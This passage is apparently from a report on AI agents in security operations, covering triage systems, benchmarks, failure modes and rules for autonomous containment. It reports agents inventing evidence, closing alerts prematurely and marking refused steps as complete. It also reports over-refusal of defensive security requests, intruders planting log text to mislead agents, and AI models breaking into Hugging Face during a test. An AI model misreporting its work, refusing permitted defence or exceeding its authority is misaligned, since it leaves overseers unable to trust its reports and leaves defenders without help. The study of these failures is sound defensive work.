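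Attacks made up 18% of the main sample, compared with about 0.01% of alerts in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, 10,000 alerts containing a single attack would yield about 117 false escalations, though analysts would still much prefer to review about 118 alerts than all 10,000.

### SENTINEL-RL: a separate model for the network graph

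Vallabhaneni and colleagues doubt that a language model can reason reliably about a large network, so their system, SENTINEL-RL, gives that job to other software. When a machine attempts too many sign-ins, the system extracts everything within two links of that machine from a graph of the network. A graph neural network compresses this neighbourhood into 64 numbers. A small decision model uses those numbers to choose whether to query EDR, the company directory, threat intelligence or the firewall, or to stop with a verdict. It can't stop until it has evidence from at least two sources.

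The decision model learned by trial and error, earning a point when its verdict matched the known attacks in the Los Alamos dataset and nothing otherwise. The system uses language models only at the end, one to check that the recommendation cites enough evidence and another to write an explanation for the analyst.

On eight days of data not used in its training, SENTINEL-RL had a precision of 0.91 and found 87% of the attack events. The paper claims the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) among comparable detectors, but its results table lists 0.89 for SENTINEL-RL and 0.92 for an older detector, LMDetect. LMDetect also found more of the attacks (99%), but its precision was lower (0.86).

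| Stage | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Sign-in rule triggers | 2.31 |
| Extract the neighbourhood from the graph | 0.08 |
| Compress it into 64 numbers | 0.05 |
| Choose an action | 0.04 |
| Critic checks the evidence | 0.07 |
| Language model writes the explanation | 3.78 |
| Total | 6.33 |

The paper's summary presents the total as a full cycle that includes human approval, but the measurement ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. The time for the first stage mostly reflects the test set-up, because the researchers fed the rule 10 events a second and the 25 events it needs take about 2.4 seconds to arrive at that rate. The breakdown also omits the queries to EDR, the directory and the other sources, which in a working SOC could easily take longer than everything else. The times do show that reasoning over the graph takes little time, and that an analyst who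 could do without the prose would have the recommendation in less than half the time.

### The 5G core system

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system that protects a telecom operator's 5G core, the central part of a mobile network that manages connections and routes traffic. Its author, Willem Berroubache, is a security architect at Orange.

An isolation forest, an older kind of anomaly detector, scores all the telemetry first, and only unusual samples reach the language models. A triage agent classifies each sample and asks a context agent about the affected equipment, including its recent history and which customers depend on it. If the pattern is new, one agent drafts a detection rule while another proposes a containment action. A reviewer agent checks both against written policy, then approves them, rejects them or passes them to an analyst. Every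 message in a case carries the same tracking number. Berroubache describes what appears to be the same system in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), and reports that this number let the team reconstruct one automated decision in about 15 minutes instead of a day.

According to InfoQ, the system cut the average time to detect incidents and the average time to respond to them by about 40% each. The operator measured this itself by comparing the new system with its previous one on the same classes of incident. The article gives neither the number of incidents nor the times in minutes, and no outside body checked the result. Since the operator replaced several things at once, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the agents rather than the anomaly filter or the more than 80 new detection rules. In June 2026, a month before the InfoQ article,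 CNCF described the system as still in development, with a rollout under way and faster detection as a goal, so the 40% is best treated as an early result.

### Benchmarks

Most benchmarks test one part of an investigation. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests the search for evidence, using logs from eight attacks staged on a fictional ski company. The logs are stored in 57 database tables. Each of the 589 test questions gives the agent an alert and asks for a fact several links away, such as the identifier of an account that the attacker used later. The agent has 25 turns and writes its own database queries without a description of the tables. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer that includes the step just before the solution scores 0.4, the step before that adds 0.16, and so on. Because of this partial credit, fewer than 60% of the answers may be correct when the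 average score is 0.6.

| Model | All eight attacks | Business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 | 0.474 |
| o3 | 0.456 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 | 0.779 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.825 |

The best scores doubled within a few generations of models, and models released since would probably score higher still. The mailbox fraud that resembles the accounts department's case was the easiest of the eight attacks for the two best models.

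Wu and colleagues also varied the set-up, using GPT-4o. Giving it a memory of rules and examples from earlier cases raised its score from 0.26 to 0.39. Removing the alert tables, as if the detectors had missed the attack, lowered it from 0.26 to 0.21, while removing everything except the alerts raised it to 0.46. So even a capable investigator depends heavily on the detectors, and raw logs can be a distraction. (The questions came from the alert tables, which exaggerates the effect.)

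*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests how well models read evidence that somebody else has collected. The models answer multiple-choice questions about threat reports and the behaviour of malicious files in a test sandbox. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), one score counts an answer only if it includes all of the correct options and no others, and a second gives partial credit.

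Researchers then moved towards testing whole investigations. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon Web Services' own agent on 794 cases, built by replaying real attack patterns in cloud accounts. The benchmark was designed to detect "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert instead of investigating it. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although the paper's results by attack type imply that the second figure is about 69%. It was weakest on malicious files, where it rejected fewer than half of the false alarms. In the real attacks, it found only 41.9% of the facts that engineers expected an investigation to uncover beyond the alert itself. An agent can therefore judge an alert correctly but miss much of what the analyst needs to contain the attack, such as which other accounts the intruder used.

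*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on incident analysis and alert triage and concluded that their reasoning and reliability still need to improve. The security company Simbian also tested 11 models, on real attack telemetry, and none passed, though Claude Opus 4.6 did best (Williams, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, April 2026). Simbian's models had to find the attack in the telemetry, whereas Amazon's agent started from an alert, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Microsoft has released CTI-REALM, which tests whether agents can develop detection rules.

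### Analysts with and without AI

Finding out whether a SOC works better with an agent requires a trial in which comparable analysts handle the same cases with and without one. A benchmark can't show this, and there is little evidence from such trials.

Ndichu and colleagues rank studies by the quality of their evidence, placing a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot among the vendor and preprint evidence, below peer-reviewed field studies. The trial had a control group, but it tested a copilot, not an agent. One of the peer-reviewed studies is about DeepCASE, which groups related events for analysts to review and isn't a language-model agent either.

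The figures for agents come mainly from the organisations that built them. Microsoft's managed service reported a 72% speed-up and the 5G operator reported 40%, but neither published a study design. Begimher and colleagues compare their agent with human analysts, who they say catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from operational records, in which the analysts worked on different cases from the agent and under time pressure, so the comparison does not show that the agent performs better.

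### How investigations fail

Agents often treat an empty search as evidence that an alert is harmless. In experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent using the common ReAct method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The resulting report can seem sound, because the agent looked for related activity, found none and concluded that the event was routine. But the agent may have searched the wrong hour, or the intruder may be on a router that sends no logs. An analyst can spot this failure by checking whether the verdict rests on records or on their absence, but a critic agent may miss it. In the one attack that AIDA missed in the second scenario, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once and found only the original alert, and the Adversary and Judge agreed with its verdict.

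A related problem is that agents can close alerts too early. Closing an alert usually ends the investigation, so it ought to require more evidence than escalating it. Four of the five methods retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. The fifth, AIDA, retrieved 44% more before closing because its rules required it. A SOC can check its own agent for this problem by counting successful searches before each kind of verdict.

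When an agent invents evidence, its claim has no matching record. AIDA's Adversary therefore checks each claim against the ledger, and an analyst can do the same if the agent cites its records. An intruder who can write to the logs can also cause false statements by planting text there to mislead the agent.

A single report doesn't show whether an agent would reach the same verdict again. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times, and its overall scores varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points, but verdicts on individual alerts can change between runs even when the average is stable. Tsegai and colleagues tested five methods that all used the same model, and 167 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by some methods and missed by others. A majority vote over three runs caught 45.8% of the attacks, while a single quick pass caught 59.6%.

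Finally, a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, may refuse to handle attack material. This happened during the response to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of all requests, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about log analysis. An agent might therefore search the sign-in records without trouble and then fail on the attachment. Requests that stated the user's authority were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%), which is a problem for agents because their standing instructions usually state their authority. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may skip the step and report the task as complete, in which case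 the refusal shows up only as a missing result.

### Why wrong closures go unnoticed

When an agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst opens it, sees the mistake and can correct the agent. But if the agent closes an alert about a real attack, the alert leaves the queue and nobody has a reason to look at it again. The SOC may learn of the error only when the intruder triggers another alert or someone outside the organisation reports the attack.

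An agent that misses attacks can still look very accurate. If 0.01% of alerts come from attacks, an agent that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

Random spot checks don't help much either. At that base rate, an agent that missed 3.1% of attacks would wrongly close about one alert in 320,000. Even if it missed 40%, a reviewer would have to open about 25,000 closed alerts, on average, to find one mistake.

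Disagreement between agents is a better guide to which closed alerts deserve a second look. The best single method caught only 60% of the 225 attack alerts, but 199 (88%) were escalated by at least one of the five methods. About one in seven harmless alerts, 143 in total, were also escalated by at least one method. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would send about 1,400 harmless ones back to its analysts.

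## Deciding which actions need no human approval

The SOC has to decide what an agent may do about its verdict before a person reviews it. Many organisations have no written policy for this. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work under strict policy, while 39% said they used it informally, with no policy.

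### An inventory of actions

An agent that may safely read every log should not necessarily be able to disable an administrator, so it makes sense to judge each action separately. A rough inventory for the company with the stolen password might look like this:

| Action | Reach | Can the SOC undo it? | How long a mistake may last | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Whatever the agent can see | Nothing changes, but a leak is permanent | No time, unless data leaks | Exposed private records |
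| Close an alert | One incident | Yes, by reopening it | Weeks, if nobody looks | The intruder stays |
| End a user's sessions | One person | Yes, the user signs in again | Minutes | Unsaved work |
| Quarantine a file | One device | Only while the saved copy exists | Hours | A missing document or broken program |
| Kill a process | One device | The program can restart, but its memory is lost | Minutes | Interrupted work, lost evidence |
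| Isolate a workstation | One employee | Yes | Until the help desk reconnects it | An hour or two of work |
| Lock an ordinary account | One employee, in every application | Yes | Until the help desk unlocks it | Half a day's work, or a missed payroll |
| Isolate a critical server | Everyone who uses it | Yes, though other systems may need restarting | Hours | An outage, perhaps for customers |
| Disable an administrator | Every system that person maintains | Only if another administrator can sign in | Hours or days | Delayed repairs |
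| Wipe a device | One device | No | Permanently | Lost data and evidence |

A reversible action may still do lasting harm, because someone has to notice the mistake before the SOC can undo it. An employee whose laptop loses its connection will call the help desk within minutes, but nobody calls to report a wrongly closed alert. Zeltser's test is therefore whether the SOC can undo an action faster than the damage spreads.

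He also sorts actions into five classes: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An action counts as a write only if the agent can reverse every change in the same system with the authority it already has. Isolating a laptop passes this test. Killing a process fails because nothing restores the program's memory, which may hold the only evidence of the attack. Quarantining a file also fails because the file can be restored only if the saved copy still exists. The test prevents a team from relabelling a dangerous action as harmless because the team has a backup that might not work.

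SENTINEL-RL, the system that reasons over the network graph, uses a simpler division. It may take only reversible measures on its own, such as ending a session, and needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also require it to write a script that reverses each action and to test the action first in a simulated copy of the network, which should catch mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates site names into addresses.

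*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines an action's reach and reversibility into a single score, though for repairing software services rather than stopping intruders. Its system, GuardedAct, calculates the score by multiplying the action's relative reach by its difficulty of reversal and subtracting the result from 1. It acts without human approval if the score is at least 0.6. Rolling back a configuration has a reversibility rating of 0.90, while restarting a service has a rating of 0.10.

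However, GuardedAct measures an action's reach relative to the most far-reaching action under consideration, so adding a worse option to the list can let an action pass without making it any safer. For example, a restart that affected 40 services would fail if the worst alternative affected 60, but pass if it affected 100.

### A rule for acting before approval

None of these tests considers how likely the attack is to be real. Let p be that probability, D the added loss from waiting for a person if the attack is real, and C the cost of the action if it is wrong. Waiting has an expected cost of p × D, and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The agent should therefore act before approval when

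p × D > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + D).

The amounts below are invented, but they show how widely the threshold can vary.

| Action | C | D | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | $500 | $50,000 | about 1% |
| Isolate a critical server | $1 million | $2 million | 33% |
| Disable all administrator accounts | $5 million | $500,000 | 91% |

The inventory helps determine C, which rises with an action's reach and with how long a mistake lasts. D is only the loss that waiting adds. For disabling all the administrators' accounts, D is fairly small because the SOC can disable the one suspicious account at once, so waiting to disable the rest adds little loss. C is large because nobody could remove the intruder or repair anything else if every administrator were locked out.

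In the earlier example, an account with three suspicious signs had a 67% probability of compromise if the signs were independent, but about 1% if a business trip explained all three. At 67%, the rule would allow an agent to isolate a workstation or a critical server, but not to disable every administrator account. At 1%, the expected benefit of isolating even the workstation is about equal to the expected harm.

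D also depends on how quickly a person responds. If an analyst reliably answers within two minutes, waiting to isolate the workstation might put only $2,000 at risk, which raises the threshold to 20%. It could therefore make sense to require approval for the same isolation at noon but not at three in the morning, when analysts may respond more slowly.

A poor estimate of D matters most for the server. Its threshold would be 83% if D were ten times smaller and about 5% if D were ten times larger, so a SOC with only a vague idea of D knows very little about when to isolate the server.

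Estimating p is difficult too. An agent's stated confidence is unreliable. The agent in AIDA, for example, reported 95% confidence that a reconnecting mail program was an attack. The share of similar past verdicts that proved correct is a better guide, provided the SOC checked them and attacks are about as common now as they were then.

### Why low thresholds need a cap

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, and 100 of them each have a 1% chance of being real. An agent that isolated a workstation for each of the 100 would, on average, stop one attack and needlessly disconnect 99 employees. With the amounts in the table, this saves $50,000 and costs $49,500, so it narrowly meets the rule, but few companies would tolerate that many needless disconnections every day for even a week.

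Under the rule, each action is assessed separately, as if the harms simply added up. In practice, the hundredth isolation does more harm than the first because the help desk already has a queue. Employees also lose patience, and a manager may switch the agent off altogether.

A cap limits the total. In one of Zeltser's sample entries, an agent with a good record may isolate up to five workstations per incident on high-confidence detections, and a sixth needs approval. After two false isolations in a quarter, every isolation goes back to an analyst. His numbers are also invented, but his limit is far below the roughly 9,000 false isolations that the agent above would make in a quarter. A limit of two implies that the organisation wants p to be far above 1% before the agent acts, whatever the formula gives.

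Caps are also useful because mistakes tend to occur together. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which maintenance leaves a company's clocks slightly wrong. One-time sign-in codes depend on the time, so many of them fail at once. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack and revokes credentials across the company. The proposed remedies include removing the agent's authority to revoke credentials company-wide and using narrower measures, such as slowing sign-ins or asking users for extra proof of identity.

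The drawback of a cap is that it restricts the agent during the largest outbreaks. If ransomware reaches 40 workstations in ten minutes, an agent limited to five will leave 35 for a person who may be asleep. A SOC that sets a low cap therefore needs to wake that person as soon as the agent reaches the cap.

### When the attacker can influence p

The rule does not account for attackers producing some of the evidence that the agent uses to estimate p. If an agent locks an account after a burst of failed sign-ins, anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out. Attackers can likewise cause outages by triggering a defence that isolates servers, and a low threshold makes this easy.

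A better estimate of p may not solve this problem, because the agent may correctly detect an attack whose aim is to trigger the lockout. The rule assumes that acting prevents the loss D, but here acting causes one. An intruder can also lower p by working slowly and using ordinary administrative tools, particularly if they can guess the threshold.

Some limits should hold regardless of p. Kang and colleagues borrow the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. For a security agent, the domain specifies which assets it may act on, at what times, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. In their example, an agent may isolate non-production devices during normal operation, needs two people's approval to act on customer-facing services, and may not revoke credentials company-wide. If the agent lacks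 current information about planned changes, it may only advise.

That last condition would help in their other hypothetical case, in which an approved data migration renames files in bulk and looks exactly like ransomware. They do allow exceptions. An agent may temporarily gain permission to isolate production machines if there is a severe ransomware warning and a fresh check confirms that systems are in a trusted state. An intruder may be able to fake the warning, so the safety of this exception depends on the check.

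When an agent reads untrusted content, Zeltser advises requiring human approval for any high-impact or hard-to-reverse action, or limiting the agent's access more tightly. This is sensible for an agent that reads web pages, but a SOC agent reads emails, file names and logs that intruders can influence. Taken literally, his advice would apply to nearly every security agent, and tightly limiting an agent's access would be the only way to let it act quickly.

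### How AgentSOC scores a response

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, propose a system that compares responses by their benefits and disruption. In their example, an intruder uses a finance analyst's stolen password and moves towards a database server. A language model suggests explanations, and other software checks each one against a map of the network and its permissions. AgentSOC then gives each response a score:

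score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

| Response | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the user's account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

AgentSOC recommends isolation. Under the design, it sends plans with a high projected impact to analysts and may carry out the others alone.

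The formula leaves out the probability of an attack, so isolation scores higher than monitoring by the same margin whether that probability is 74% or 1%. If the formula weighted containment by this probability, isolation would score higher only above about 8%. The language model generated a harmless explanation, a misconfiguration, but the system discarded it because the network map linked no service or scheduled task to the user. The system could also discard such an explanation simply because the map was out of date.

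The whole analysis took about half a second, nearly all of it for running the language model. That is fast enough, but the test is weak evidence that the choice was good, because Roy and Singh used a made-up network of 50 machines and simplified impact scores, and AgentSOC only simulated its responses.

The test proposed in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to the decision rule. It would require an agent to support its assessment with log records, weigh data security against availability and business continuity, and predict what would happen if nobody acted. These three requirements correspond roughly to p, C and D.

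### Levels of autonomy

People often describe an agent's authority with a single level. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the six levels of driving automation to distinguish automation, which follows set steps, from autonomy, which adapts to unplanned situations. He cites XBOW, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, as an example of confusing the two, because its makers called it fully autonomous although their security team reviewed its reports before submission.

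*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels for research systems. Zeltser uses five levels and assigns one to each kind of action, and the level numbers in the two scales don't match.

| Level | Mayoral-Vilches | Zeltser | Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person works without tools | A person does everything | AI only recommends |
| 1 | A person directs every tool | AI recommends and a person acts | AI assists a person |
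| 2 | AI helps to plan and a person acts | AI acts after approval | AI does parts of the work, with approval at critical points |
| 3 | AI completes defined scenarios and a person handles exceptions | AI acts within limits and a person handles exceptions | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |
| 4 | AI handles nearly the whole process under oversight | AI acts and a person audits afterwards | |
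| 5 | AI handles every task in all conditions | | |

A buyer therefore learns little from "level 3" without the name of the scale. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser calls the step from level 2 to level 3 on his scale the biggest jump in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action.

Mayoral-Vilches built his scale around penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, and he gives each system one level. A SOC agent can reasonably have different levels for different actions. It might read logs at Zeltser's level 4, isolate workstations at level 3 and need approval to delete anything. Calling it a level 3 agent leaves out the rule that deletions need approval, which is probably what its owner most needs to know.

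The comparison with driving has other limits. Kang and colleagues point out that a security failure can spread across many customers and suppliers, while a car crash happens in one place. Security agents also face opponents who try to make them fail, which is rare on the road.

### Autonomy in attack and defence research

Shahriar and colleagues used their scale to compare 47 offensive systems with 35 defensive ones.

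| Level | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 39 (83%) | 5 (14%) |

The paper also reports that 17% of the offensive systems and 86% of the defensive ones keep some form of human approval. Both figures follow from the systems' levels, because the paper counts every system below level 3 as keeping approval.

The decision rule largely predicts this difference. Researchers usually run attack agents against practice targets, where a mistake does almost no harm, so C is close to zero and there is little reason to wait for approval. A criminal isn't harmed by the victim's outage either, whereas a defender is harmed by both the attack and its own mistakes.

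The survey covers research systems, so it can't show how much authority companies give the agents they buy. It also has little on containment. Only six of the papers dealt with incident response, and the one top-level defensive system it names works on threat intelligence, where a mistake doesn't disconnect any users.

### The dispute over waiting for people

Vendors and trade writers who favour more autonomy mainly cite speed. Aubley's *The Defender's Dilemma* (2026) presents autonomous AI as essential because traditional defences struggle to keep pace. His *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) is subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash". Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) warns that AI now finds and exploits vulnerabilities at machine speed, and proposes "governed, agentic defense".

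When the fastest intruder takes 27 seconds to spread, a SOC that waits ten minutes for approval will act too late to stop it. This is a strong argument that D can be large, but it doesn't show how often an agent would be wrong or how much harm its mistakes would do, and vendors rarely publish either figure. One vendor, Sublime Security, accuses its competitors of selling more autonomy than they have engineered, and argues that customers cannot simply buy full autonomy because a system must first prove reliable in testing.

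Government agencies start with how much harm a mistake could do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends human approval for actions where errors would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

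This guidance covers agents of every kind, and its recommendation that organisations configure agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain is poorly suited to defence. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that pays invoices, but a security agent that stops during an attack gives the intruder more time. The guidance has no equivalent of D.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published separate guidance on cyber defence on 27 May that comes closer to an answer but is hard to apply. The Directorate would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", but it also asks for approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating one laptop fits both descriptions, because it also changes the laptop's state. Elsewhere in the guidance, the Directorate supports running several response playbooks at machine speed, with people overseeing high-impact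 decisions, so it probably doesn't intend to require approval for every isolation.

On 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the Five Eyes advice to cyber defence. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and advised starting with lower-risk uses, keeping human approval for high-impact actions and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It didn't define high impact or specify what evidence would show that assurance had matured.

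Microsoft wants its agents "governed", and the Australian guidance allows some autonomous action, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Both positions are compatible with what *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls an action envelope, in which an accountable person decides in advance which reversible actions the machine may take immediately, and people review them afterwards. The envelope would usually include isolating a workstation but not disabling every administrator account.

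They don't settle what to do about the critical server. Under *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the machine needs approval for any action outside the envelope and isn't allowed to act without it, even when there's no time to wait. Suppose isolating the server falls outside the envelope, p is 70% and nobody answers the telephone. With the earlier amounts, waiting has an expected cost of $1.4 million, and isolating the server $300,000. A SOC can avoid this situation by keeping somebody on call who answers within minutes, or by approving a smaller step in advance, such as blocking the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses while customers keep using it.

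## Isolating devices, accounts and files automatically

Whoever decides which actions software may take on its own also needs to know what an intruder can still do after each one. For example, isolating a laptop doesn't stop an intruder from using a stolen password on another computer, and disabling the account doesn't stop a program already running on the laptop.

### Running a suspicious file in a sandbox

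If the invoice email had also carried an attachment, a sandbox could have opened it on a disposable virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and recorded which programs the file started, which settings it changed and which addresses it contacted. The test usually takes minutes, so it protects the employee only if the mail system holds the attachment until the test finishes.

Malware can behave differently in a test environment. Some programs check for virtual hardware or suspiciously little memory, others wait for mouse movements, and others do nothing until the test has probably ended. Sandbox makers respond by simulating a user, filling the machine with old documents and speeding up its clock. But they can't prepare for every condition. For example, a program written for one victim might run only on a computer on that victim's network.

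The file may also download its hostile code from the attacker's server instead of containing it. A sandbox without internet access would record the attempt but never receive the code. Internet access helps, but the server may send something harmless to an address that the attacker associates with a security company, and the attacker may learn from the connection that somebody is examining the file. A clean result is therefore weak evidence, like an agent's search that finds nothing.

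### What each action leaves open

| Action | What it cuts off | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | One running program | Copies set to start again later |
| Isolate a device at its own network connection | Nearly all of its traffic | Programs on the device, and stolen passwords used elsewhere |
| Have other devices refuse it | Its traffic with protected computers | The internet and unprotected computers |
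| End an account's sessions | Current sign-ins | A new sign-in with the same password |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins | Sessions already open, and other accounts |
| Confine a cloud workload | Selected connections | The flaw that let the intruder in |

To isolate a device, the EDR software on it blocks almost all network traffic except its own link to the vendor's service, so analysts can still monitor the device and release it. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists several ways this can go wrong. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN loses contact with the service too, and some web proxy settings may prevent a device from recovering. On Linux, isolation ends if an administrator changes the firewall rules. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them. If a device is offline, Microsoft Defender keeps trying to isolate it for three days,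 and then an administrator has to issue the command again.

When Microsoft Defender "contains" a suspect device, every other computer running Defender refuses traffic to and from it. This works even on a device with no security software of its own, such as an intruder's laptop plugged into the office network. But the instruction can take up to five minutes to reach the other computers, and Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an unsigned blog post, gives the example of a compromised laptop in a coffee shop, where isolation works but containment doesn't help until the laptop returns to a network with protected computers.

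Defender has a narrower form of containment for critical servers that blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic. A domain controller, which checks everybody's sign-ins, can keep working, but the intruder may still be able to use the connections that remain open.

Defender can also contain a user account without disabling it in the company's directory. Protected devices then refuse the account's file-sharing and remote-desktop connections and end its existing remote sessions. This would slow an intruder moving between office computers, but it probably wouldn't stop the one in the accounts department's case, who reads the mail from another country and never needs to connect to an office computer. To stop that intruder, the SOC has to disable the account in the identity service and end its sessions.

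Disabling one account may not be enough, because a person often has several. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) began rolling out a way to disable a person's linked accounts in one step. Microsoft also warns that software that routinely makes sure all active employees have working accounts could switch a disabled account back on during the attack.

In the cloud, an intruder may be inside a pod, a small group of programs that run together. Deleting the pod destroys evidence and often achieves little, because the software that manages it starts an identical copy with the same flaw. Since November 2025, Microsoft has offered a preview of an alternative that blocks the pod's access to sensitive interfaces, which an intruder could use to spread or gain more privileges. An analyst starts the block during an investigation.

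### Preserving evidence and releasing a device

Isolation is usually better than switching a machine off, because it leaves the memory intact. The SOC can then collect evidence before it stops any process or wipes anything. Microsoft's evidence package for Windows lists the running processes, network connections, scheduled tasks and programs that start automatically, and includes the security log. It does not copy the processes' memory, so an investigator who needs that has to collect it separately. Collecting the package may fail if the battery is low or the connection is metered, which is quite likely for an employee working from a hotel.

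Reconnecting an isolated device takes one click, but responders should first remove anything that would restart the attack, replace the passwords used on the machine and close the intruder's way in. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* likewise puts release after the SOC has mitigated the risk and finished investigating. Automatic user containment, however, ends within five days whatever the investigation has found. This time limit protects an employee who was wrongly cut off, but it also lets an intruder wait for the containment to end.

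The person on call may also lack the authority to undo a mistake. Ending user containment requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises customers to reserve for emergencies. If an isolated Windows computer stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces its release, but the script works only on that device and expires after three days. On Windows, the user sees a notification that the SOC has isolated the computer. Macs and Linux machines show no such notification, so their users will probably report a broken network to the help desk.

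### How attack disruption decides

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption, the most fully documented system considered here, takes most of these actions. According to Microsoft's overview, it correlates signals from devices, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls, and disables, contains or isolates them.

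The available responses are fixed in advance, but statistical models help decide when to use them. Microsoft lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, but does not say how much the language models contribute. Fixed controls therefore differ from agents more clearly in what they are allowed to do than in how they reach a decision.

Microsoft defines "confidence" as a detector's precision, and keeps it at 99% or higher for containment actions. The figure therefore describes the detector's past record, not a probability calculated for the current case. New detectors first run in audit mode, where they record the actions they would have taken without carrying them out. Microsoft then gradually releases the detectors that meet its requirements, and its experts continue to review the detectors' actions.

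This procedure is sensible, but it depends on correctly marking each verdict as right or wrong. Microsoft marks them by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and experts' classifications. The first two resemble the methods that produced the verdict, so if they repeat the original mistake, a false alarm may count as a success.

Customers can exclude accounts, devices and addresses from automatic action, though Microsoft advises against it. Attack disruption acts without approval even on device groups set to "semi" automation, although the name suggests that a person must approve each action. To prevent this, the customer has to choose "no automated response". trackr.live, quoting Microsoft's documentation, notes that if a customer has exempted an application from manual isolation, for example so that backups can continue, automatic isolation will also leave it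 connected.

Automatic isolation is the newest of these actions. Microsoft released it in preview in May 2026, and it covers only workstations that run Defender's EDR software. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party selection of release notes updated on 26 November, lists no extension to servers. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation lifts after "a defined window", but neither this article nor Microsoft's overview gives the window's length. A SOC with nobody on duty at weekends would need to know whether an isolation that starts on Friday night lasts until Monday.

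### QNET: isolation in 128 seconds

In August 2026, Microsoft described automatic isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user had opened a malicious file that used mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program, to fetch more code from the attacker's server. When that code ran, two of Defender's detection engines reacted within the same second.

| Time | Step | Seconds since previous step |
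|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two engines detect the activity | |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the device | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Isolation starts | 14 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 12 |

Defender isolated the device because the malicious code was already running on it and there was no sign of lateral movement. The decision took about four fifths of the 128 seconds. The whole sequence was much faster than the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but it would have been too slow to stop the fastest recorded breakout, which took 27 seconds.

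The 128 seconds began with the first high-severity alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had nearly an hour on the computer before isolation. A table in the same account contradicts this, giving the time as about 09:23:20. Microsoft also writes that the computer was isolated before the second stage could establish persistence, meaning a way to survive a restart. But its timeline records that the second stage ran and that there were suspicious registry changes, which suggested preparations for persistence.

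After isolation, Defender recorded no further downloads and no attempt to spread, though nobody can know how far the attack would have gone otherwise. Killing mshta.exe would have been a narrower response, but it would have left anything the attacker had set to start later. Defender can also restrict a computer to programs signed by Microsoft, but mshta.exe is one of them, so a signature check alone would have let it run. Since March 2026, Microsoft has recommended that customers block all outbound connections from mshta.exe. At QNET, that would probably have stopped the download without disconnecting anyone from the network.

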